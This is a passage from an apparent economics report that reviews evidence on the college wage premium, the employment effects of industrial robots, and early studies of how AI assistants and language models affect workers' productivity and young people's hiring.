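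A more fundamental limit for the basic income debate is that the premium is a ratio, so it would not change if automation halved everyone's pay. Katz and Murphy also measured wages only among full-time workers who had spent at least 39 weeks of the year in the labour force, so a person who lost a job and gave up looking would soon drop out of the sample. Wage records can therefore show which workers gained relative to others, but they provide little evidence of a lasting fall in demand for labour as a whole, which is the first premise of the automation argument.

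### The American premium since 1914

*Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) applied the same equation to a century of data and estimated the elasticity at 1.62. The table gives the paper's average annual changes in log points, which are close to percentages, rounded to one decimal place.

| Period | Relative supply of graduates | Implied relative demand | Graduates' relative pay |
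|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 2.6 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 1999–2017 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The wage premium for graduates, including those with postgraduate degrees, rose from 49% in 1979 to 96% in 2017. Slower growth in the supply of graduates accounts for 62% of the change in the premium's growth from the previous four decades, and faster growth in demand due to technology accounts for the other 38%. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, but those born in 1987 had only 1.1 more than those born in 1951.

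After 1999, demand for graduates grew only about half as fast as in the previous two decades. Autor, Goldin and Katz find this slowdown puzzling because robots and software were advancing in those years, though they acknowledge that a model with only two groups of workers may miss the effects of those technologies. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) allow the elasticity of substitution between graduates and high school workers to change over time. They estimate it at about 2.5 in data up to 1996 and about 6 since then, which means that employers can now interchange the two groups much more easily and a degree sets workers apart less than it did. A 20% increase in graduates would once have lowered the ratio of graduate to high school pay by 7%, but would now lower it by 3%.

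McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports that the premium for people with a college degree but no higher degree was 39% in 1980, 79% in 2000 and slightly less in 2023. Bengali told McKay that this pattern began long before the recent spread of AI and should not be attributed to it.

The pay gain from an extra year of education has grown most at the highest levels, a pattern the averages hide. According to Autor, Goldin and Katz, each year of college was associated with about 8% higher hourly pay in 1980 and 15% in 2017. The figure for each year of postgraduate study rose from 7% to 19%, while for a year of school before college it stayed at about 6%. Rising returns to education explain three quarters of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 38% of the growth between 2000 and 2017. Most of the later growth was among people with similar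 education, especially graduates.

APLU's *New U.S. Census Bureau Research Shows Growing College Earnings Premium* (2025) reports that in 2024 workers with a bachelor's degree earned 80% more than those who stopped at high school. The College Investor, citing the College Board's 2026 report, puts the gap that year at 62% among full-time workers aged 25 and over, with median pay of $81,800 for those with a bachelor's degree and $50,600 for those with a high school diploma. The size of the premium depends on the definition, but it is large on both measures.

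### Graduates without graduate jobs

The skill premium leaves out graduates who are out of work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks unemployment among recent graduates, meaning people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that their rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter. The national rate was 4.2% in September, according to SparkyData's *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap* (2026). The New York Fed also found that 42.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that do not usually require a degree, though it cautions that such jobs are not always badly paid or unskilled.

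Most of the evidence points to causes other than AI for young graduates' difficulty finding work, although many people blame AI. All4Ed (2026) cites research by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed, who found that young graduates' unemployment advantage over young people with only a high school education is the smallest since the late 1970s. Graduates have been finding jobs more slowly for decades, so the trend is older than AI. According to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*, New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder to train newcomers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) blames low hiring across all industries.

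In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June, July and August 2026 because they thought this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for any effect to appear. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young workers without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped searching. This rules out a general collapse in the job market for new graduates by that summer, but an average over all recent graduates can hide losses in the occupations where AI does the most.

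### The compression after the pandemic

The gap between high and low pay narrowed sharply after 2020, for reasons that had little to do with skill. Between January 2020 and September 2022, real hourly wages rose by 6.4% at the 10th percentile, where only a tenth of workers earn less, but fell by 0.7% at the median and 2.7% at the 90th percentile. These figures come from *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets*, NBER's summary of *The Unexpected Compression* by Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023). In the revised study, this narrowing offset about a third of the growth in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles over the previous four decades.

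Autor, Dube and McGrew attribute this to competition between employers. Jobs were plentiful, so low-paid workers could easily leave, and the gains went mostly to young people without degrees who changed employers. They earned more without getting a new qualification. Dube finds in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that most of the compression remained in November 2025, although pay for the lowest earners grew weakly that year.

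It is less certain that the college premium itself fell. Autor, Dube and McGrew find that it did. *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (Bengali, Sander and colleagues, 2023) also finds a fall, and traces it to faster raises for high school graduates. But Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) find that the premium has risen slightly since the pandemic. They suggest that the results may differ because they derive weekly pay from annual earnings, while Autor, Dube and McGrew use hourly wages. *Unexpected Compression*, a Markus' Academy discussion of the research, also raises the possibility that office workers took part of their raise as flexible hours and work from home, which wage records don't include.

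### How much of it was automation?

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) replaced the two education groups with 500 narrower ones and asked whether the groups that fell behind were the ones whose tasks machines had taken over. They started with the part of the fall in each industry's labour share of income that was associated with robots, specialised machinery and software. They then assigned the lost tasks to the groups that did the industry's routine work, meaning work that follows explicit rules, such as assembly and bookkeeping. If automation reduces an industry's labour share by 10%, and a group is twice as concentrated in routine jobs there as the average worker, the measure counts that group as having lost 20% of its tasks in the industry.

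Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that relative wage declines among groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. This estimate covers only differences between groups, not the widening gaps among people of the same age and education.

The result also changes what a high premium means. Katz and Murphy's D rises in the same way whether computers make an engineer more productive or a robot takes a welder's job, but the welder is worse off only in the second case. Their figures fit a mixture of the two. Between 1979 and 1987, real weekly pay fell by about 18% for men with a high school education and up to five years' experience, while it rose by about 11% for male graduates with the same experience. On this reading, the rising premium partly reflects harm to people without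 degrees, which supports the case for a basic income as much as the case for training.

### Trade, unions and minimum wages

Other forces could have produced the same pattern. Imports may replace the work of less educated people, and weaker unions and lower real minimum wages may reduce their pay even if technology does not change.

Katz and Murphy estimated how trade affected demand for workers by calculating how much labour of each kind American factories would have needed to make the imported goods. Between 1979 and 1985, trade reduced relative demand for men who had not finished high school by between 0.6% and 1.5%. For women without a high school diploma, many of whom sewed clothes or made textiles, the reduction was between 2.2% and 4%. Trade therefore helped raise the skill premium, but Katz and Murphy judged its effects small compared with the growth in the supply of graduates over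 the same period. Most of the shift towards graduates also took place within industries, whereas trade mainly moves work from one industry to another. Their trade figures end in 1985, before most of the competition from China, so they don't show the effect of trade in later decades.

Institutions are harder to separate from technology, because D includes any effect they have on relative pay. Autor, Goldin and Katz accept that strong unions and government wage policy compressed pay in the 1940s, and that unions and minimum wages did so again in the late 1970s. They also accept that the weakening of these institutions may account for some of the apparent growth in demand after 1979. They still credit technology with an important role, because graduates made up a growing share of firms' workers even as they became relatively more expensive. If the decline of unions had only made other workers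 cheaper, firms would have had a reason to hire more of those workers instead.

In the 2021 working paper that preceded their article, Acemoglu and Restrepo report that declining unions and the growing market power of firms do not appear to play a major role, although their measure of automation picks up some offshoring. The pandemic is a reason for caution, because if competition between employers can undo a third of a four-decade trend within a few years, employers' power over pay probably helped create it.

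### Supply in Japan

Japan shows how much the supply of graduates can matter. Its college premium stayed roughly flat from the mid-1980s while the American one climbed, even though firms in both countries could buy the same computers. Bengali and colleagues cite a comparison by the economists Daiji Kawaguchi and Yuko Mori, who attribute part of the difference to faster growth in the number of Japanese graduates. According to the equation, a country with America's demand growth between 1979 and 1999 would have had to raise its relative supply of graduates by about 4.2% a year to keep the premium flat, almost twice the actual American rate. Japan also differs in how firms set pay and how long people stay with an employer, so supply may not explain the whole difference.

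### A worker of 50

The records support the critics of a basic income on two points. For most of the last century, technology and other changes raised demand for educated workers, and education paid well on average. But countries raise the supply of graduates mainly by sending more young people to college, and these graduates gradually replace retiring workers with less schooling. This adjustment happens between generations, whereas the second premise of the automation argument concerns workers already in mid-career.

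A high school graduate who loses a job at 50 and spends four years earning a bachelor's degree would break even at about 61, before counting tuition. The College Investor puts the average gain from the degree at $22,200 a year after tax, or 56%, which implies that a high school graduate keeps about $39,600. Four years without that wage would cost nearly $160,000, which would take about seven years to earn back. Someone who started at 18 would break even at 29, with more than 30 years of higher pay to come. Study would cost the older worker less if no job at the old wage were available, but the calculation also rests on two assumptions that make the degree look better. The first is that a new graduate of 54 earns as much as a typical graduate, although many graduates have decades of experience in their field. The second is that the degree accounts for the whole pay gap, although people who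 go to college also differ from those who don't in ability, family background and other ways.

A premium also reflects the technology in use when economists measured it. Bengali and colleagues fitted the older version of the model to data up to 1996 and projected it forward. By 2023 it overestimated graduates' relative pay by about 28%. A worker who had trained because of that forecast would still have earned more than a high school graduate, but much less than it predicted. Most of that error had built up before language models could do any graduate's work.

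## Industrial robots: what happened to regions, firms and workers

Wage records show which groups of workers gained relative to others, but not whether machines caused this, or which machines. Researchers can test the effect of industrial robots more directly because they know roughly which industries bought them and when. If robots complement skilled labour, engineers and graduates should gain where robots are introduced, even as welders lose.

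The International Federation of Robotics argues in *The Impact of Robots* (2026) that robots take over tasks rather than jobs, raise demand for highly skilled workers and do not lower wages overall. The federation represents robot makers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. However, it accepts that demand for low-skilled workers falls in industries such as car-making and logistics.

### Industries in 17 countries

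The federation also collects the data that most researchers use. It surveys robot suppliers every year and covers about 90% of the world market. A machine counts as an industrial robot if it is automatically controlled, reprogrammable and able to do several kinds of task, such as welding, painting and packing. Looms, lifts and cranes don't count, because they have a single purpose or need an operator. The survey counts robots by country and industry, but doesn't record where in the country they are or which firms own them.

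Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, used these figures to compare industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Because industries that buy many robots may differ from others in ways that also affect jobs, they predicted adoption from how many hours people had previously worked in occupations that robots could replace, and from how much of the earlier work involved reaching and handling. They found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the whole period. Robots also lowered prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did.

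The federation relies on this study most, but its results are less secure than they look. A few industries bought nearly all the robots. An EconPol working paper that re-examined the data, also called *Robots at work*, reports that the gap in adoption between the middle of the sample and the 95th percentile was almost 90 times the gap between the 5th percentile and the middle. The original study therefore largely compares car or electronics factories with industries that hardly use robots, such as education. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, show that the results depend heavily on which industries are included, and argue for comparing only manufacturing and mining. Industry figures also don't track people who change industries or stop working.

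### American and German regions

Comparing places solves part of this problem, because most people who lose a factory job look for another one nearby. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, did the same with 402 German counties. Since nobody had counted the robots in each place, both teams estimated them from local industry:

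exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots the industry added per thousand workers)

Suppose carmakers added 100 robots per thousand workers and every other industry added one. A town with a fifth of its jobs in car factories has an exposure of 20.8 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1), while a town with no car factories has an exposure of 1. If robots reduce demand for labour, employment should do worse in the first town.

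The first town may also do worse for other reasons. A slump in Detroit destroys jobs and also changes how many robots carmakers buy. Union pressure for higher wages may also push a firm to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adoption. A slump in Detroit does not drive robot purchases in Sweden, so adoption there is more likely to reflect what robots had become able to do. Dauth and colleagues did the same for Germany, using adoption in seven other European countries.

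The method would fail if something else had hit the same industries in all these countries at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this by controlling for imports from China and Mexico, among other things. They also found that the most exposed zones had not done worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
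| Robots added per thousand workers | About 1 | About 4.6 in the average county |
| Local jobs per additional robot | 6 lost | 1.7 lost in manufacturing, 2 gained in services |
| Local wages | Fell | Fell in manufacturing, rose in services |
| Occupations that lost most | Machinists, assemblers, material handlers, welders | Machine operators |

In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. Factories accounted for about a third of the fall in demand for labour. The rest came from businesses such as shops and builders, whose customers had less to spend.

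These local figures leave out gains that all Americans shared, such as cheaper cars. To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which each robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, which implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs. This estimate is less certain than the local ones because it depends on the model's assumptions about how regions trade.

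The losses may also change over time. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their study period to 2014, the local effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and some of the lost employment came back. If so, the automation argument for a basic income would rest on lower pay rather than permanent joblessness.

### No gain for American graduates

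The American results count against the claim that robots complement skill. Employment and wages fell for every education group up to and including college and professional degrees. People with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain either, which surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo. One explanation they offer is that robots, unlike computers, do not directly help highly educated people do their work. Another is that these people also lose when local spending falls. No group of occupations showed a clear gain in jobs, so any new work for robot technicians was either too small to show up in local data or went to other places.

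Less educated workers still lost more. Wages fell for all but the best-paid 15% of people without a college degree, while among graduates they fell mainly for the lowest-paid 15%. Robots can therefore widen the gap between graduates and everyone else without making graduates better off.

Acemoglu and Restrepo ran the same comparison for information technology and for capital in general, and found that both tended, if anything, to go with rising employment and wages. This result fits the task model. Much of the evidence for capital-skill complementarity concerns equipment as a whole, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of robots.

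The American study's main weakness is its dependence on one industry. The car industry's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots, and American carmakers had other troubles in these years. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of car-industry robots and other robots separately and got similar results, but the estimates for other robots are less precise.

### Germany's missing factory jobs

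Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, yet Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment. Manufacturing lost jobs in the counties exposed to robots, and services gained about as many. Most of the gain was in services that firms sell to other firms, such as cleaning, security and information technology. Some of these may not have been new jobs, because German manufacturers were contracting out more of their work in these years. A cleaner who moves from a carmaker's payroll to a contractor's is then counted as a service worker, although no job has been created.

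The estimates are also imprecise. Counties with similar industries tend to fare similarly, so 402 counties provide less information than 402 independent cases would. Once Dauth and colleagues adjust their margins of error for this, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The finding that total employment did not fall is more robust, because it held in every version of the analysis.

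Few existing factory workers became unemployed. Workers in exposed counties were more likely than others to stay with their original plant. About three quarters of this effect came from people who moved to a different occupation within the plant, usually one with better pay and less routine work. They made this move without going to university. This is the strongest evidence so far against the premise that people whose tasks disappear cannot move into better work, but it concerns people whose employer kept them on and had other work for them.

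The manufacturing jobs disappeared mainly because factories hired fewer people. More than half of the lost jobs would otherwise have gone to people who had not yet started work in 1994, most of them probably children or students at the time. They took service jobs instead, and more of them got degrees and fewer did apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think these young people may have ended up better off.

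Unions may explain some of the difference between the two countries. In German regions with above-average union membership, workers were twice as likely as those in other regions to stay at their plant because of robots, and manufacturing employment fell only about a third as much. These regions may also differ in other ways. Germany also exports more than six times as much robot equipment per worker as the United States, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, so some of the jobs building robots for other countries are in Germany.

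### Two decades in the lives of German workers

Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994. They compared workers at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots, whose industries added 26 robots per thousand workers, with those at the 25th percentile, whose industries added five to six. Over 20 years, the more exposed workers spent 171 more days with their original employer. They earned about €3,400 less in total, or 8.7% of one year's pay, but this earnings difference could be due to chance.

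This average combines gains and losses. People who stayed with their employer earned more, while those who had to leave earned less and did not easily recover. Among machine operators, the more exposed group lost about 41% of a year's pay over the 20 years, or about 2% a year. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Engineers, scientists and managers gained slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

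Education predicted the results less well than occupation did. Workers who had completed an apprenticeship, which takes years, lost about as much as workers who had not. Graduates did better, but the margins of error are wide, and Dauth and colleagues conclude that they cannot detect a bias towards skilled workers. A qualified machinist, for example, is skilled at work that robots can also do. Retraining for another qualification therefore helps only if it leads to tasks that machines cannot do.

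The sample includes only people who were between 22 and 44 in 1994 and had been in the same job for at least two years, so it leaves out those for whom the premise about moving into new work matters most. A study by Bessen and colleagues, which Dauth and colleagues cite, found that older workers in particular were more likely to leave firms that invested in automation.

### Firms that buy robots grow

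Researchers who study individual firms usually find that robots create jobs. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms raised output by 20% to 25% and employment by about 10%, although labour's share of their costs fell. These firms were already doing better than others, so it is hard to be sure how much of the growth came from the robots. Firms that did not adopt robots lost many jobs.

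In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified 598 French firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. These were about 1% of the firms in the sample but employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. The adopters added workers, though production workers became a smaller share of their workforce. Their competitors lost more jobs than the adopters gained, so employment tended to fall overall where robots spread.

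Anders Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019) found that Danish firms that bought robots expanded, shed production workers and hired technical staff. Humlum used a model of the Danish labour market to estimate that robots had raised average real wages by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by about 5%. Older production workers lost most, while younger ones could still move into technical jobs, where pay was rising. Of all the robot studies, this one fits the complementarity claim best, but the benefits of complementarity depended heavily on a worker's age.

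Finland provides the clearest exception. Hirvonen, Stenhola and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, studied a government programme that subsidised new machinery for manufacturers. Firms that received the money hired more people, and the educational mix of their workforce did not change. They had mostly used the machines to make new products rather than the old ones with fewer workers. The study shows that modern factory equipment does not necessarily favour educated workers, but it does not contradict the Danish results because it covers advanced machinery in general rather than only robots.

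The International Federation of Robotics cites further studies that differ on which skill groups gained. Deng and colleagues found that plants made 24% more new hires in the year they adopted robots, mostly engineers, technicians and managers. Adrianto and colleagues found that employment rose in all skill groups, including production workers. The 24% figure covers only hiring, so it doesn't show whether total employment grew. If a plant with a stable workforce of 1,000 normally hires 100 people a year, a 24% rise means 24 extra hires, and the plant would still shrink if 30 more people than usual left.

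### Why firms gain jobs and regions lose them

Counting jobs at rival firms resolves most of the conflict between these results. Suppose two factories, A and B, each sell 1,000 chairs a week and employ 100 people. Factory A installs robots and needs only 80 workers for every 1,000 chairs. It cuts its price, sells 1,500 chairs and employs 120 people. Customers buy only 100 more chairs in total, so B's sales fall to 600 and its workforce to 60.

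| | Chairs before | Workers before | Chairs after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A, with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 120 |
| Factory B, without robots | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 60 |
| Both | 2,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 180 |

A researcher who studies only factory A finds that robots raised employment there by 20%. One who compares A with factory B finds an even larger gain, because B lost jobs. Yet the robots reduced employment in the industry as a whole by 20 jobs. With A selling 1,500 chairs, the industry would have kept all 200 workers only if total sales had risen by 15%, to 2,300 chairs.

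The exposure measure avoids this mistake by assigning the industry's robots to every town that makes chairs, whichever factory bought them. Both towns therefore count as exposed, and the measure captures B's losses. Regional studies also include the shops and restaurants where B's former workers spent their wages, which no study of factories can do.

While firm studies are too optimistic about total employment, regional estimates are too pessimistic if applied to a whole country. People all over the country pay less for chairs and spend the difference on other things, and the jobs this creates may be far from either factory. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate is about half their local one for this reason.

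In a meta-analysis, *Will Robot Replace Workers?*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024) combined 644 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19 of them. They found signs that negative results were more likely to be published, and after correcting for this they put the average effect close to zero. This is a reason not to rely on the American study alone. But the average combines studies that count rivals' losses with studies that don't, so it does not measure what robots did to any actual economy.

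### Robots that can leave the factory

Nearly all of this evidence concerns robots in factories, and the regional data end in 2014. The industry's centre has since moved to China, which now installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots each year, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Chinese government has also announced a plan to dominate humanoid robotics by 2027. Results from American and German car towns may not apply to Chinese factories, where wages, unions and demand growth are different.

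Mobile and humanoid robots could also change the result. In Germany, services made up for the loss of factory jobs, with growth in business services such as cleaning and security, but robots were rare in services at the time. If robots learn to clean offices and patrol car parks at a low enough price, they will compete for the jobs taken by young people whom factories no longer hired. The federation expects people to keep the work that needs dexterity and adaptability because robots are built for repetition. Developers of humanoid robots are trying to remove that limit, and we cannot tell from studies of welding arms whether they will succeed.

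### The size of the losses

Even the most pessimistic of the major estimates shows losses much smaller than the automation argument for a basic income requires. A wage cut of 0.42% costs someone earning $50,000 a year $210, while a basic income of $1,000 a month would pay $12,000 a year. Estimates using the same local method show that imports from China reduced employment about two and a half times as much as robots did. Acemoglu and Restrepo also considered a scenario in which the world's stock of robots quadrupled in a decade, which would have added 5.25 robots per thousand American workers and lowered the employed share of the population by one percentage point. At that rate, the share would fall by ten points only if the country added more than 50 robots per thousand workers, and it added about one between 1993 and 2007.

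Such projections assume that each additional robot has the same effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that the response may be different once robots are widespread. The effect could shrink if firms invent new tasks for people, or grow if there are fewer other jobs for displaced workers to move into. Germany added several times as many robots per worker as the United States without a fall in total employment, which gives some reason to doubt that the damage must grow with the number of robots.

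The gains from robots went largely to owners. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, one more robot per thousand workers raises income from capital by 1.87% while wages fall. This supports the argument for sharing the income from machines, through a robot tax or by other means, even though most people still have jobs.

The losses were concentrated among workers who did routine manual work, especially those whose employer had no other work for them. In Germany, many of the others affected were young people whom factories never hired. Unemployment insurance would not have covered them, but most found work in services.

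## AI at work: experiments and employment records

Industrial robots mostly took over routine manual work. Language models write, program and answer questions, which employers used to pay educated people to do. If AI affects jobs as robots did, a limited group of workers will lose out and total employment will hardly change. But if AI can do skilled work, people who retrain may be moving into jobs it will take next.

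Workplace experiments show how AI changes the output of people who already have jobs, and employment records show whether employers are still hiring for those jobs. So far, experiments have generally found that AI raises novices' output, while employment records suggest that employers are hiring fewer novices.

### Help for novices

The best-known workplace study, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covered 5,179 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The employer introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Suppose one team gets the assistant in January and resolves 15% more problems an hour by May, while a team that waits until June improves by 5%. Anything that affected both teams equally, such as easier questions, cannot explain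 the ten-point difference. The comparison would still mislead if managers had given the assistant first to teams that were already improving faster.

The agents resolved about 14% more problems an hour with the assistant, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). New and less skilled agents gained the most, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the most skilled and experienced agents gained little. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones when they used the assistant, which suggests that it passed on what the best agents knew.

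That assistant ran on a model older than ChatGPT, so the size of the gain is out of date, but the same pattern appeared in a newer trial with a stronger design. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with support agents on Alibaba's e-commerce platform. The fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings had the largest improvement in ratings and the largest estimated cut in time per chat. Agents could choose when to use the assistant, so the trial measures the effect of having access to it.

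### Skilled users and AI agents

In other kinds of work, skilled people gain more. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of a group of Kenyan business owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. One likely reason is that business owners have to judge which advice to follow, whereas a support agent's question usually has a known answer. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and better advice would require less judgement from the recipient.

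AI can also help with work that requires a postgraduate degree. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports a trial in which two AI tools, one of them OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, raised the quality of legal work on most of the tasks.

The newest tools are agents, which carry out a whole task, such as changing a program and testing it, while an assistant only suggests the next step. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the trial with later tools and reported in 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish about 18% faster, though the margin of error included no effect. Many participants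 held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger.

These trials measure how well a person works with AI, so they cannot show what happens when a firm gives the whole task to an AI agent and hires nobody. This limitation matters more as AI agents improve. The trials also don't show how many people a firm will want once each person produces more. If customers ask the same number of questions and each support worker resolves 14% more, the firm needs 12% fewer support workers (1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.88).

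### Measuring exposure to AI

To find the effect of AI in employment records, economists first have to decide which jobs it can affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mainly uses a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The score is based on O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, as ½ if that would require extra software built around the model, and as 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four score 1 and two score ½, has an exposure of 0.5. Software developers, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks score high, while cleaners and manual labourers score low.

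The score describes which tasks AI could speed up, not whether firms use AI for them or whether the people who do them gain or lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also use the Anthropic Economic Index, which estimates what share of conversations with the AI model Claude relates to each occupation's tasks. The index separates conversations in which people hand a task to the model from those in which they work on it with the model. It measures actual use, but only by one company's customers. Also, a person who hands over a task may just have more time for the rest of the job.

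### The 19% gap

The American records come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the full-time staff of a fixed set of these clients, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment at each age had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

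Job loss was not widespread in the sample. Total employment grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the two most exposed groups had kept pace with the other three, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employ 89, which is 19% fewer. This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

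Although the gap is large among young workers, it is small relative to the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 in those groups therefore comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.21 × 0.57 × 0.10).

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, as German factories did when they installed robots. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not quit or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly changed either, but the data exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

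The best evidence that AI is responsible is the link between employment and how people use AI. In occupations where people hand over tasks to Claude unusually often (one standard deviation more than average), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about ten percentage points less. The effect shrinks with each older age group. Where people tend to work on tasks with Claude, employment did not fall in the same way, and for workers over 40 it grew slightly faster. Among young people in the most exposed jobs, losses were also largest in the states that use Claude most, although those states may differ in many other ways.

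### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

None of this proves that AI caused the gap. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. However, many of the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to earlier rate changes, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was still about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall. The measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may miss effects on office jobs, but interest rates look like the weakest of the rival explanations.

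Firms may also have hired too many people in exposed jobs during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so the end of the boom could explain only about 13 of those points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was best known, makes little difference.

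Remote work is harder to rule out, because jobs that people can do from home are often also jobs that AI can do. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that remote work weakens firms' incentive to hire young people. New York Fed researchers blame it for most of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler compared the two causes using online profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and jobs became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. In the payroll data, the link weakens only a little, to about 15 points. Young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that they cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work cannot easily explain. The two causes may also work together, since firms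 that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates lowers it from 18 points to 9, and the smaller figure is barely distinguishable from chance. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect.

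The payroll figures may also not represent the whole country, because the firms in the sample are larger than average and few have under ten employees. In a large Census Bureau survey, young people's employment grew two points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in the payroll data was 13 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both put the difference at more than 20 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. Some young people who would once have joined a large firm may have found similar work with employers outside ADP's sample. That would help to explain why Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026.

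### Denmark, France and Canada

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and matched their answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. Comparing people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out any larger than 2%. The same was true of early-career jobs. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers had taken on new tasks such as checking what the AI produced.

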